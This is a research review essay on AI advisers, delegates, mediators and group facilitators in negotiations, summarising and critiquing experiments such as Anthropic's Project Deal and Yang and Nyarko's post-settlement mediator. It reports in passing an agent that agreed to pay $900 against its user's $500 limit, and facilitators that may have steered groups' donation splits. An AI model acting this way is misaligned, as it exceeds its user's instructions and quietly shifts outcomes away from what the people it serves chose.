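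Each of the three players starts with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone. The software gives each player a private value for every other colour, set at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each makes three offers per game. The other two players privately accept or decline each offer. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random for the trade. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, each player's average gain over three games became a cash bonus.

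Suppose two players both value a green chip at $0.50, but she values a blue chip at $0.20 and he values it at $0.90. If she gives him nine blue chips for nine green ones, she gains $2.70 and he gains $3.60. Qian and colleagues found that people like such one-for-one swaps, but the habit can prevent good trades. If she valued a blue chip at $0.55 instead, she would lose five cents on every one-for-one swap and should refuse. Yet if she gave him eight blue chips for ten green ones, she would gain $0.60 and he would gain $2.20.

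Each group played one game with each of three kinds of help, in random order:

- The adviser recommends an offer or a reply and explains why. The player can send it, edit it or ignore it.
- The coach comments on an offer or reply that the player has already drafted.
- The delegate makes the offer or reply itself. The player can read its reasoning but can't change or stop the move.

Players chose at every turn whether to use the AI's help or act alone. All three versions of the help ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with nearly identical instructions. The researchers didn't tell players how good the help was, and players couldn't see when somebody else was using it.

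### How much of the advice got through

The surplus in the last row is a share of the most a group could have gained if it had known everyone's values. In the earlier study, groups without AI reached 53.7%.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers made with the AI's help | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Replies made with the AI's help | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
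| Group surplus | 54.3% | 56.3% | 62.1% |

The remaining 21.4% of players would have chosen no AI. One player who preferred the adviser liked having "full control", and another who wanted no AI didn't trust it.

When players asked the adviser for an offer, they sent its suggestion unchanged 70.6% of the time. Those who edited it reduced the size of the trade more often than they increased it. The coach had less influence. Players kept their own draft offer 69.5% of the time, and their decision to accept or decline 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite. Multiplying these rates by how often players asked for help suggests that about 39% of all offers in adviser games were unedited AI suggestions, and that the coach led players to change only about 13% of offers in its games.

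The delegate's groups were the only ones that did noticeably better than groups without AI. The evidence for this gain is only suggestive, because the difference of 8.4 percentage points is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.03) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Zhu and colleagues conclude that people preferred a form of help that earned them less, because reviewing the AI's offers let them weaken good ones.

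The comparison group also had less practice, because its members played two games while Zhu and colleagues' groups played three. Those groups did best in the third game, at 61.1% compared with about 56% in each of the first two, so practice could explain nearly two points of the difference from the earlier study. Practice can't explain why the delegate did better than the adviser, because the researchers balanced the order of the games.

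### Did reviewing the advice cost people money?

Each player earned about 72 cents more in a delegate game than in an adviser game, a difference of 18%. This follows from the number of trades and their average value:

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted trades, out of 729 offers | 324 | 372 | 352 |
| Average joint surplus per trade | $2.94 | $2.82 | $3.20 |
| Average surplus per player per game | $3.92 | $4.32 | $4.64 |

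Players' edits to the AI's offers can't explain much of this gap. Unaltered AI offers made up 39% of all offers in adviser games and 49% in delegate games. If these offers were what raised earnings, the adviser should have produced a gain of nearly seven points, but it produced only 0.6. The edits were also small, removing an average of about half a chip from trades that typically involved around twelve.

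Adviser games had fewer trades, which accounted for about half of the gap. Offers made with the adviser's help succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for offers that players in the same games made alone. (Zhu and colleagues describe these as the rates at which adviser users and non-users accepted offers, but the underlying counts add up to the 729 offers and 324 trades.) The adviser may have encouraged bolder offers that other players refused. But the delegate's offers succeeded only slightly more often than adviser-assisted ones, at 45.9%, and that difference could easily be chance.

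The AI wasn't far ahead of people. In simulations, groups made up entirely of the AI reached 59.5%. If delegation only replaced human offers with better ones, groups that delegated half of their offers should have reached between 53.7% and 59.5%, but they reached 62.1%. Perhaps people and the AI complemented each other, or the delegate groups were a little lucky. In a supplementary analysis of individual earnings that accounted for how often players used the AI, neither the adviser nor the coach differed significantly from the delegate.

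Lack of time, rather than distrust of AI, may also have led some players to ignore the coach's advice. They had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took more than ten seconds on average to respond. Drafting an offer, waiting for the coach and revising the draft could take 35 to 40 seconds.

Review may also protect people, but it had little chance to do so here, because the AI was given the exact value of every chip to its user and instructed to maximise that value. The instructions also prohibited offers that would lose the user money and discouraged one-for-one swaps of single chips, so the researchers had already guarded against two likely mistakes. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro simpler instructions, both models proposed money-losing trades more often than people did, and sometimes offered five chips for one. Anyone reviewing those offers could have saved money by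 rejecting some of them.

Even the improved instructions contained a mistake. One of the two example answers requests four red chips but describes them as blue in its explanation to the user. There is no sign that this caused errors in the games, but a user could catch this kind of mismatch before sending an offer when the AI is an adviser, and not when it is a delegate.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that cautious, equal swaps also build trust, which would make reviewing worthwhile in longer relationships. This is plausible for colleagues or regular suppliers, but the experiment didn't measure trust, and strangers who would trade chips for about an hour had little reason to build it. Review is most useful when the AI doesn't fully know what its user wants, and this game removed that problem.

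### Gains for people who didn't delegate

In delegate games, trades that people proposed and accepted without AI created an average joint surplus of $3.11, compared with $2.68 in adviser games and $2.75 in coach games. If these averages hold for all the offers that people made themselves, those offers account for most of the delegate's apparent advantage over the adviser.

Zhu and colleagues explain this as a benefit that spread through the group. The delegate proposed larger trades with unequal numbers of chips, and people who accepted them gained more than they did from offers made without AI. The delegate's users gave up a little, gaining slightly less per trade on average, which made others more likely to accept. An aid told to serve one person can therefore direct part of the surplus to someone else.

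The most striking figure concerns players who made all their own offers in a delegate game. They gained 21.8% of their group's maximum surplus, which is 21.6% more than players in the earlier games without AI. They also did better than the people who used the delegate, who gained 20.1%. A selfish player might conclude that it is best to let the others delegate. (These players weren't entirely unassisted, since they could still let the delegate reply to offers.)

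There are several reasons to doubt that other people's delegation caused this increase. The increase isn't statistically significant after correction (p = 0.16). People also chose whether to delegate, so good bargainers may have preferred to make their own offers when they couldn't edit the AI's. Adviser games had a similar number of successful AI-assisted trades, yet players there who made their own offers did slightly worse than players without AI. Players whose opponents made more offers through the AI also didn't earn significantly more. Zhu and colleagues warn that self-selection probably explains at least part of the result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign delegation at random.

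The result might also change if people knew they were dealing with an AI. They might distrust its offers, as people often distrust an opponent's proposals. Or, as Qian and colleagues suggest, they might bargain harder once they realised that AI agents tend to concede.

### Showing likely agreements without recommending one

An aid can also give people information and leave the offers to them. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, tested a display that marks in green the terms both sides might accept. Acting as tenants, 32 people negotiated a lease with GPT-4, which played a landlord instructed to maximise its own score. They negotiated one, three, five or seven issues at a time, with seven options for each issue.

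Without the display, tenants' scores held steady up to three issues and then fell sharply, but with it they didn't fall significantly even at seven. The display also brought agreements closer to Pareto optimality, by an average of 12.4 points with seven issues but only 0.09 with one, where there is little to keep track of.

However, everyone completed four negotiations without the display before doing four with it. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people couldn't forget what the display had taught them. That concern is fair, but by the second half everyone had also practiced against the same landlord, which may have helped most in the hardest negotiations. Giving the display to only half of the participants would have avoided both problems.

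The display can steer people too. One issue was which utilities the rent would include. The best option for the two sides together was all utilities plus cleaning, worth 100 points to the tenant and 35 to the landlord. Suppose the landlord instead proposes the middle option, worth 55 and 65. The software gives that option a weight of up to 0.8, its two neighbours 0.4 and every other option 0.1, including the best one. It then adjusts for earlier offers and the tenant's payoffs, but its first step favours whatever the landlord has just proposed. The display could therefore strengthen the influence of the landlord's offers without recommending anything.

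*When AI Joins the Table* (Rana, 2025) reports much larger benefits from keeping control. In its experiment, 120 senior executives negotiated the sale of a law library. Those with AI used it during an hour of preparation and could consult it again in one three-minute break. When only one side had AI, buyers with it did 48.2% better than their counterparts, and sellers with it did 40.6% better. When both sides had it, joint gains were 84.4% higher than without AI.

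If these figures are right, people can benefit greatly from AI without handing over control. But the evidence for such large gains is thin. There were only 15 negotiations per condition, and Rana's summary gives no margins of error. The summary also reports 28.7% more information sharing when both sides used AI, whereas the notes to Rana's podcast episode, *The Future of Negotiation* (on AI meets Negotiation Expertise), describe a decrease. The podcast promotes Rana's own website on AI negotiation.

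### A market where nobody could step in

At the other extreme, people can brief an agent once and see only the finished deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market of this kind among 69 employees who volunteered at the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices and in what style. Agents based on Claude then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack workspace without checking with anyone. Each person had a $100 budget, which Anthropic later paid as a gift card, plus their sales and minus their purchases.

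Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know about this difference, or which copy would count, until they had completed a survey. In the copy that counted, all the agents used Opus and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

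The random assignment makes it possible to measure how much money a weaker agent cost its user. The average price across all four markets was $20.05, and the median was $12.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received when selling the same item | $2.68 more |
| Price paid when buying the same item | $2.45 less |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher (not significant) |

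In the most striking case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The average differences were far smaller, but were still about an eighth of the average price. These estimates may be slightly too high because they cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities.

The price gap moves money from one colleague to another, while a missed deal may leave both without something they wanted. At about five deals per person, counting purchases and sales, the price gap would cost someone with Haiku roughly $13 in a week, plus anything lost through missed deals.

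The size of the disadvantage probably varies a lot between markets. Stanford HAI's article *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a separate study of agents bargaining over retail prices, in which buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable. Anthropic's volunteers were also unusual because they worked for the company that made the agents, were willing to let AI trade their belongings and were dealing with colleagues over small sums. A landlord or a car dealer would have more to gain from using a stronger agent, but a customer with thousands of dollars at stake might also watch a weaker one more closely.

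### A disadvantage that was hard to notice

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being balanced. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage.

These averages are weaker evidence than they look. If one end of the scale meant "unfair to the buyer" and the other "unfair to the seller", someone with Haiku might rate a purchase at 3 for being too expensive and a sale at 5 for being too cheap, and the average would still be 4. A measure of how unfair each deal seemed, whoever it favoured, would avoid this problem.

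The survey also asked people to rank the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. This split could easily be due to chance, or it could reflect a real but modest preference for Opus. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant by the usual standard. People also rated their satisfaction with individual deals slightly higher with Opus, but this difference wasn't significant either.

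People may also have ranked what they got rather than how well their agent bargained. Someone might reasonably prefer a market where Haiku overpaid by $3 for a book they had long wanted over one where Opus got a good price on something dull. That makes satisfaction a poor guide to whether an agent got good terms.

Even so, Anthropic's worry about unnoticed losses is reasonable. Participants could compare results from four markets, which ordinary customers can't do. Someone who sold the bike for $38 in a single market might be happy with the sale and would have no way of knowing that a better agent could have sold it to the same buyer for $65. A person whose chatbot suggests too low a salary has the same problem, but can at least check the figure before using it.

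### What people could still control

Once the market opened, participants could influence their agents only through what they had said in the interview. Some had asked for friendly bargaining, while others wanted their agents to make very low offers. Aggressive instructions didn't significantly raise the chance of a sale or lower the price that buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

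At least some agents followed their instructions about style. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent played the part throughout. But in this market, which model someone had seems to have mattered more than how they told it to behave. This may not hold elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompts affected how well their agents performed.

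Agents can also break a clear instruction. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent agreed to pay $900. Software could prevent this by checking every offer against a fixed limit before sending it. Zhu and colleagues propose such a system for delegates, in which users would set a minimum gain, a maximum trade size and a list of things the agent may not trade. Users would also have 5 to 30 seconds to veto each move before it took effect. The researchers haven't tested whether users would accept this arrangement or whether they would use the veto to cancel good offers.

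The fixed limits would have stopped the iPhone purchase, but not the one in Project Deal where an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent was right about his taste, but he could have told it in a few seconds that he didn't need a second snowboard.

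## Neutral AI mediators between two parties

Each agent in Anthropic's market bargained for one person and knew little about what the other side wanted. A neutral mediator can ask both sides what they want and, if they confide in it, may find terms that suit them both but that neither would have risked suggesting. Researchers have recently tested language models as mediators after two people had agreed on a sale and during a dispute over a refund.

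### Reopening a deal that is already safe

Raiffa (1985), in *Post-settlement settlements*, proposed that people who have just made a deal should let a neutral third party try to improve it. In a post-settlement settlement, the third party talks to each side separately and drafts a replacement. The first deal stands unless both sides accept the new one. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes a simpler version in which the two sides pause after agreeing and ask each other whether they can make the deal better for both.

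In the kitchen dispute, the client has a reason to keep quiet about the crooked doors during bargaining, because a carpenter who knew how much she wanted them fixed could hold out for more money. Once they have agreed on a price, she can tell a mediator that the repair is worth $500 to her, the carpenter can admit that it would take only $150 of his time, and the mediator can add the repair to the deal.

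*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) makes this argument about timing and cites a supporting experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang. Suppliers in the experiment knew which project location a buyer liked best. If that location was also the cheapest for suppliers, revealing it before an auction could drive the price down, while revealing it afterwards let the winner keep the savings. Before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended the buyer's favourite location, compared with 94% of winning suppliers afterwards.

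But the first deal protects only the terms it contains. Any extra payment between $150 and $500 for the doors would suit both people, so the client still has a reason to tell the mediator the work is worth only $200 to her. People can be more honest when they want the same thing, as in Yang and Nyarko's example of a buyer and a seller who both want to close quickly.

### Why people turned down better deals

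Software has offered this kind of help since the 1990s. *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (Rangaswamy and Shell, 1997) tested a program called Negotiation Assistant, which helped people analyse their own preferences and compare offers against them. In a simulated sale, 29 of 68 pairs who used it made trade-offs between issues that benefited both sides, compared with 4 of 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email.

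The program's post-settlement step was much less successful. It was meant for inefficient deals, those that allow a Pareto improvement. Yang and Nyarko report that 14 pairs reached this step with an inefficient deal, but only six reopened the deal and three improved it.

Inspire, a website for simulated negotiations, had similar results with far more people. Its users bargained over bicycle parts, with four issues and 180 possible packages. If they reached an inefficient deal, the site showed them up to five efficient packages and guaranteed that they could do no worse than the deal they had. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) found that only 66 of 318 people with inefficient deals tried to improve them, and about 40 of the 66 ended with an efficient one. In a later study of Inspire by Johannes Gettinger and colleagues, of 163 pairs with inefficient deals, 52 entered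 the post-settlement phase and 21 improved their deal.

Cray and Kersten call it puzzling that people would reject a risk-free gain. Neither the time left before the deadline nor how friendly the opponent had seemed explained who continued. People who had made more offers were more likely to continue, perhaps because they had momentum or because they were less happy with the deal.

Part of the answer may be that the gains weren't real. Both programs calculated better packages from preferences people had entered before negotiating, and Inspire didn't let them revise those preferences at the post-settlement stage. Some of Rangaswamy and Shell's participants said their preferences had changed during the negotiation, which made the suggested packages unattractive. They also had to bargain with the other person again, which revived the discomfort of the first round and may not have been worth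 a small gain in the program's score.

### A private interview and a second contract

Yang and Nyarko tried to remove both obstacles. In January 2026 they recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain. The seller played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer played a small business owner. Each pair could chat and make binding offers with a price and any other terms they wanted.

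In the control group, the first agreement was final. In the other group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried to improve it in three steps:

1. The model interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had read the agreement and the chat but not the person's confidential instructions, though people could paste these in. It first asked about their situation and goals, and then suggested terms they might like.
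2. A second instance of the model read both interviews and drafted a new agreement.
3. Each person saw the old and new agreements side by side and privately accepted or rejected the new one. It replaced the old one only if both accepted.

Both people accepted in 65 of the 75 pairs that had reached an agreement. One person refused in nine pairs, and both refused in one.

The model kept the agreed price in 73 of its 75 proposals and lowered it in two, and the median stayed at $2,500. It added other terms to every proposal, covering closing dates and payment in 70 cases and the work and fees of transferring the domain in 65. Pairs had seldom written such terms themselves. Only 12 of these 75 first agreements, and 8 of 83 in the control group, contained anything besides a price, and most of those extra terms just restated the price or who would own the domain.

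The people with a mediator were also happier afterwards:

| Statement, rated from 1 to 7 | Control group | With AI mediator |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| The agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

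All of these differences except the last are statistically significant. Satisfaction increased by 0.74 points (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11), or 0.44 standard deviations.

### Accepting a deal and gaining from it

Yang and Nyarko infer from the acceptance rate that the model could routinely find Pareto improvements, but participants in this experiment weren't well placed to judge whether a deal was better for them. The inference would be reasonable if they had understood both agreements and known what each term was worth to them, because nobody would knowingly swap a deal for a worse one. Even then, two indifferent people might accept without either gaining.

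None of the participants owned the domain or would ever have to transfer it. A participant playing the seller could accept a new agreement that required a month of helping the buyer set up the site, without losing the several evenings this would take a real seller. The bonus of up to $3 didn't solve this problem, because it depended on how good the final agreement was, including terms other than price, and the instructions gave no formula. A participant could reasonably guess that a longer, more professional-looking contract would earn more. Yang and Nyarko didn't score the agreements, so there is no independent measure of whether either side gained.

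Participants also had reasons to accept the proposal that had little to do with its terms. According to the instructions, the AI would look for "win-win improvements". Participants had less reason to discount a proposal from the AI than one from their opponent. Yang and Nyarko suggest that this may offset people's attachment to the deal they already have, but it would also make them more likely to accept a useless proposal.

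Yang and Nyarko's 87% acceptance rate isn't comparable with the 13% of pairs who improved their deals in the later Inspire study, because Yang and Nyarko treated acceptance itself as the sign of improvement, while Inspire judged deals by its users' stated preferences. Hakimov's trial of mediation software is better designed to show whether accepted recommendations help people, because the researchers know each participant's fallback and can count how often people accept a recommendation that leaves them worse off.

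The satisfaction ratings are separate evidence of a benefit, but the control group had no interview. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that people may have been happier because someone had asked what they wanted, because they had received an offer described as win-win, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Clarity ratings were no higher than the control group's, as they should have been if people had simply felt more positive about everything, but the control group's average was already above 6 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. Giving the control group the same interview, followed by a proposal that only restated their agreement in more formal language, would show how much the new terms mattered.

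### Whose idea were the extra terms?

The interviewer's suggestions may also help create the wishes it records. For example, a seller might first think of a closing deadline because the AI mentions one, and then say she would like one. When the second instance satisfies that wish, the seller's acceptance looks like a success.

Yang and Nyarko had another model, GPT-5.5, list the terms that came up in 152 interviews and whether people wanted them. It didn't record who raised each term first, but the pattern is suggestive:

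| Term | Interviews that mentioned it | People who wanted it, out of those with a recorded view |
|---|---|---|
| Public recognition or promotion | 109 | 29 of 105 |
| Responsibility for the transfer, and help with it | 95 | 49 of 94 |
| Closing deadline and timing of the transfer | 81 | 53 of 80 |
| Professional opportunities and relationships | 57 | 13 of 57 |
| Ownership and legal assurances | 19 | 16 of 18 |

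Public recognition came up in more interviews than any other term, but only 28% of people with a recorded view clearly wanted it. The AI probably introduced it in most of these interviews, since so many people are unlikely to have raised a term they didn't want. Legal assurances came up rarely, but nearly everyone who discussed them wanted them, as one would expect if people tended to raise that subject themselves.

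These figures also suggest that people didn't just agree to whatever the AI mentioned, since most didn't endorse public recognition, even in a three-minute chat with little at stake. Prompting someone can also help them find out what they want. The client in the kitchen dispute might have stopped noticing the doors and thought of them again only when a mediator asked whether anything else needed fixing, but her wish to have them fixed would still be real.

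Researchers could examine this by asking people what they want both before and after the interview. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which 38 students spent 8 to 10 minutes with an AI or a human mediator to prepare for a simulated conflict between roommates. Before and after the conversation, they rated how much they cared about chores, guests and quiet hours. The researchers treated a rise in these ratings as a sign of entrenchment and a fall as a sign of flexibility. If Yang and Nyarko had asked participants to list their wishes before the interview, they would have known which terms the participants already had in mind. They could have measured the AI's influence on the rest by randomly varying which terms it suggested.

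### What the veto protects

Yang and Nyarko's procedure gives people unusually good protection. Anyone who disliked the AI's proposal could keep the original deal without explaining why to the other person. A couple using amica can also reject its suggestion, but they usually have no agreement to fall back on. The AI in Yang and Nyarko's procedure also left the price alone in almost every case, so it could hardly have shifted much money that way.

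The mediator could still have shifted some value through the other terms. If an agreement keeps the price at $2,500 but makes the seller pay a $100 transfer fee that the buyer and seller would otherwise have split, the seller is $50 worse off. She might accept because she likes the rest of the package, or because she doesn't notice.

A veto also doesn't ensure that people share the gains evenly. If the mediator proposes that the client pay $160 extra for the doors, she gains $340 and the carpenter gains $10. If it proposes $490, the gains are reversed. Both people should accept either proposal, so a mediator could favour one side in every case and still have a perfect acceptance rate. People would have to trust it to divide the gains fairly, and lawyers disagree about whether digital intermediaries can workably owe their users duties of loyalty as "information fiduciaries".

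### An AI steps into a quarrel

A mediator's clients in a dispute may be too angry to try to agree, unlike a buyer and seller who have already agreed on a sale. *LLMediator* (2023), which describes an early system based on GPT-4, discusses letting the model send messages directly to the parties and warns of the risks. In one example, the model's output seemed to indicate that one party was responsible for packaging a product safely, which could look like taking sides.

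*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared messages that models and people wrote for 50 invented disputes. The models' messages did better overall in a blind evaluation, but no real parties reacted to them.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediators in live disputes, using a scenario about a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a negative review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies. People played all 164 sellers, but GPT-4o always played the buyer, because Hale and Gratch wanted to produce more disputes that needed mediation.

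Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human one or none. The human mediators were 50 people recruited online who had read short instructions, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with professionals. For the AI mediator, a small model read each new message and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. Both human and AI mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue, which real mediators have to find out.

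Sellers had divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each mattered to them. On average, they gave 38.9 points to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to getting the buyer's review removed and 15.1 to receiving an apology. The AI buyer gave 57 to a full refund and 14 to keeping its review. If the mediator proposed a full refund in exchange for removing that review, the buyer would gain 43 points compared with no refund and no removal, but an average seller would lose 8.6. If the buyer also apologised, the seller would gain 6.5 points overall and the buyer's score would stay the same.

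### Calmer sellers, but no clear rise in settlements

Hale and Gratch's results vary widely in strength. Each p-value in this table is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

| Result | p-value |
|---|---|
| Disputes without a deal: 47.3% with AI, 58.0% with a human, 54.2% with no mediator | 0.53 |
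| The change in sellers' negative emotion depended on the type of mediation | 0.01 |
| The same test for anger alone | 0.07 |
| AI's effect on joint points, relative to a human's, grew with the scope for trade-offs | 0.056 |
| The same test for the seller's points | 0.04 |
| The same test for the buyer's points | 0.16 |
| AI suggested trade-offs at 38% of opportunities, humans at 7% | below 0.001 |

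The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that AI mediation prevents deadlock. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because with 50 to 59 disputes per group, the gap between AI and no mediator had to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant.

To measure emotion, Hale and Gratch had GPT-4.1 rate the seller's messages before and after each intervention. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 when the AI intervened, but didn't change significantly with a human mediator. Sellers might have calmed down anyway, because a mediator tends to step in when tempers are high. To test this, they had the small model mark where it would have intervened in the disputes without a mediator. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly at those points.

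But "negative emotion" combined anger, fear and sadness, and the model's ratings of fear and sadness had almost no correlation with people's ratings of the same messages. Its anger ratings correlated moderately with people's (0.58), though the result for anger alone wasn't significant. The AI probably did calm sellers a little, but the headline result depends partly on emotions the model couldn't measure.

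The finding on joint gains is also tentative. The AI's results improved relative to the human mediators' as the two sides' priorities became more different, which gave them more to trade, but this doesn't show that the AI produced higher scores on average. A dispute without a deal counted as zero points for both sides, so the scores partly reflect how many people settled as well as how good their settlements were. The analysis also left out disputes without a mediator, so the AI may only have done better than untrained human mediators who weren't helping. Sellers' priorities weren't stable either. When they divided their points again afterwards, the average correlation with their first ranking was 0.58, so a deal that scored well on their original priorities may not have been the one they wanted by the end.

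### The effect of an AI buyer

In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) had earlier run the same jersey dispute between pairs of people, and about 18% of those disputes ended without a deal. Disputes were more likely to fail when sellers answered the buyer's anger with their own, so calming the seller seemed a promising way to help.

With GPT-4o as the buyer and no mediator, the failure rate was three times as high. This may be partly because the AI buyer bargained badly. In one dispute that Hale and Gratch reproduce, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, removed its review and apologised. The buyer refused to apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake, although apologising would not have lowered its score. The seller lost patience, the buyer walked away and both scored zero.

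A mediator that can get GPT-4o to agree to a deal may not be as good with an angry person. It might even have an advantage with another OpenAI model, if that model responds well to the mediator's writing style. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that their results may not apply to disputes between two people. The joint points also include those of the AI buyer, which could not benefit from a refund.

### Who writes the compromise

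The AI and human mediators differed most clearly in what they wrote. In Hale and Gratch's examples, the human mediators told both sides they would have to compromise, while the AI mediator proposed complete packages. One combined an apology from the buyer, the removal of the seller's review and a 20% store credit, although store credit wasn't among the issues the two sides had been asked to settle.

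This kind of help could break a deadlock, but it also gives the mediator far more influence over the terms. In both of the AI's sample messages, the full-refund option required the buyer to pay for return shipping. A buyer might gladly accept this small cost to end the argument, but it favours the seller, and a buyer focused on the refund may never ask why the mediator included it.

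## AI facilitators in group decisions: shifted outcomes, satisfied participants

A group that has to divide a budget or agree on a policy is harder to help than a buyer and a seller, because its members may form their preferences as they talk. The facilitator, who runs the discussion, can then influence the decision just by choosing which remarks to repeat. Language models can now facilitate live text chats.

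### Five minutes to divide a donation

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at Google DeepMind in which groups of three strangers helped divide a real $7,200 donation. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget between three of nine charities, discussed the split for five minutes in a text chat, and then privately split the budget again. The average of their final splits was the group's decision. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the real donations, so participants had a reason to agree but gained nothing personally from any particular split.

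The first experiment had 204 participants and compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. Each had brief instructions to help the group explore its options and agree on exact percentages. The second experiment had 675 participants and compared two Gemini facilitators with different styles against having no facilitator. The summarising facilitator recapped people's views and pointed out common themes, and was instructed not to suggest figures. The principles facilitator looked for six problems, such as a silent member or quick agreement without reasons, and usually responded with a question. Every group tried all three conditions of its experiment in random order.

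| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0 to 100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Words written by the three participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
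| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Variance in members' number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Agreement rose slightly less with the principles facilitator than with none, although Parisi and colleagues describe the effects as consistently positive. Agreement also had little room to rise, since at least half of the groups without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

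The facilitators seemed to change where the money went. Groups gave less to the Global Fund for Women, which funds organisations led by women, when either facilitator was present. The charity received $712 from the second experiment, about $65 less than it would have without the two shifts, assuming all groups had equal weight.

### How a summary could move money

Parisi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the transcripts. Facilitators tend to repeat the splits that people propose, including unusual ones. Repeating a figure that one person mentioned in passing can turn it into a formal option, which then acts as an anchor. It may also become a focal point, an option people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. A focal point would be especially useful to a group that has five minutes to decide and is rewarded for agreeing.

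In one discussion from the first experiment, a participant suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to one that houses orphans. Another had given the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing, but was happy to change. Gemini mentioned the 50-50 split in five messages over a minute and a half, and the group adopted it. Averaging the two proposals would have given the orphans 10%.

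This example doesn't establish that Gemini caused the result. All three participants preferred the animal charities, and Gemini twice asked whether they wanted to keep something for the orphans. The first participant offered to switch to 50% each only nine seconds after Gemini's first summary, and may have been responding to another participant's message. Afterwards, the group congratulated itself on agreeing.

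Another transcript shows two more direct ways to influence a group. GPT-5 mini began by offering three ready-made splits, and one participant picked the second. Later it averaged everyone's figures but misread one participant's 20% for a rainforest charity as 40%, so it proposed 21% for the rainforest and 45% for aid to Sudan, when the correct averages were 14% and 52%. Time ran out four seconds later, before anyone had a chance to correct the error, which was larger than the average shift away from the women's charity.

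### Is it really steering?

The experiments' main purpose was to measure agreement, and Parisi and colleagues describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory. With nine charities and five facilitators, they could make 45 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of those would be significant by chance. The result for the women's charity is stronger, with a reported p-value below 0.001.

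However, the test assumes independent observations, and three people who have just agreed on a split aren't independent. If the researchers counted each person separately, the true margin of error could be up to 1.7 times as large. At that upper limit, a p-value of 0.001 would become about 0.06.

The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the results very well either. The principles facilitator, which mostly asked questions, had a larger effect than the one that summarised. Repeating unusual proposals would lower a charity's average only if most of the unusual proposals for it were low. Parisi and colleagues point out that the shifts were larger for charities whose allocations varied more, but chance would produce the same pattern, because averages of widely scattered figures vary more between samples.

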